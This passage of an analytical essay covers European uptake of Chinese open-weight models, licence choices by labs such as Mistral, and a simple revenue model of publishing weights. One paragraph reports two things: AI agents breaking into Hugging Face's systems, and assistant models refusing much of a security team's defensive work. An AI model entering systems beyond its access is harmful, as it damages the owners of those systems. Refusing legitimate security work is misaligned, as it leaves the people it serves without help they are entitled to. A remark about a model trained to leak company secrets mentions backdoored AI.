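The August commentary on Huxiu cites more independent accounts, though they are hard to interpret. The Financial Times reported that the shutdown had deeply affected European companies' thinking and that more of them were using Chinese models for some tasks. Siemens, for example, had expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud division to build Qwen into its industrial software. Such deals normally take longer than six weeks to negotiate, so talks probably began before the shutdown. The Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek's V3, a model that DeepSeek had already replaced by April, so price explains the move better than politics does.

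Hugging Face turned to open weights because of models' refusals rather than a government order. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, its security team asked Anthropic's models for help, but they refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. The team then switched to an open model from Z.ai.

The interruption probably increased interest in self-run models among large, regulated customers, and some of that interest went to Chinese labs. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, thinks Chinese open models have never been more attractive to Europeans but warns Europe against depending on them. Stock gives a similar warning, citing Chinese export controls, and adds that someone could train a model to leak a company's secrets. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but his concern about export controls has some basis, since Beijing proposed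 its rules two weeks before he spoke.

There is much less evidence that the interruption changed what labs publish. Mistral had released Large 3 under a looser licence six months earlier. The Korean contest had started in 2025, and Apertus and K2 Think were already out. LG moved to the Apache licence about six weeks after the shutdown, but a simpler explanation is that it was matching SK Telecom, its rival in the contest. The terms of Large 4 do suit customers who fear being cut off, because internal use is free and only hosts pay. Big customers benefit most, because the standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. A small company will have to rent from a host, and the host needs Mistral's permission.

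### Public money and late arrival

The licences in this group correspond more closely to the source of funding than to the law. Apertus, K2 Think, A.X K2 and K-EXAONE 2.0 all had government support, and all use Apache 2.0. Mistral and Cohere depend on customers for revenue, and both restrict commercial use of their larger models. Exceptions include Motif, which was in the same state contest as LG, and Falcon 180B, for which an Emirati government institute wrote the hosting condition. Still, a ministry that funds a model to spread its use at home has little reason to limit who may sell it.

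A lab that arrives late also loses less revenue by publishing its weights. The hypothetical lab in the discussion of spillovers earned 80 with private weights. Publishing would have cost it 20 in hosted sales and brought in 14, so it kept the weights private. A weaker lab with half the sales would lose only 10 to other hosts. If it still gained 14, it would earn 44 by publishing and 40 by not publishing. This fits Mistral, whose Large 4 scored 26 on an index of general ability when GLM-5.3 scored 32 and the best closed model scored 59. It doesn't fit Cohere, which is also behind but doesn't allow commercial use of Command A, perhaps because its customers pay for private installation.

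Foreign market rules can still affect these labs by restricting their competitors. If the United States barred American companies from hosting Chinese models, some customers would move to Mistral, whose Large 4 is already on Microsoft's cloud. Mistral's sales would rise, and it would stand to lose more by publishing its weights. If the invented lab's sales doubled from 40 to 80, keeping its weights private would again be more profitable. An American ban on Chinese models could therefore lead a French lab to publish less.
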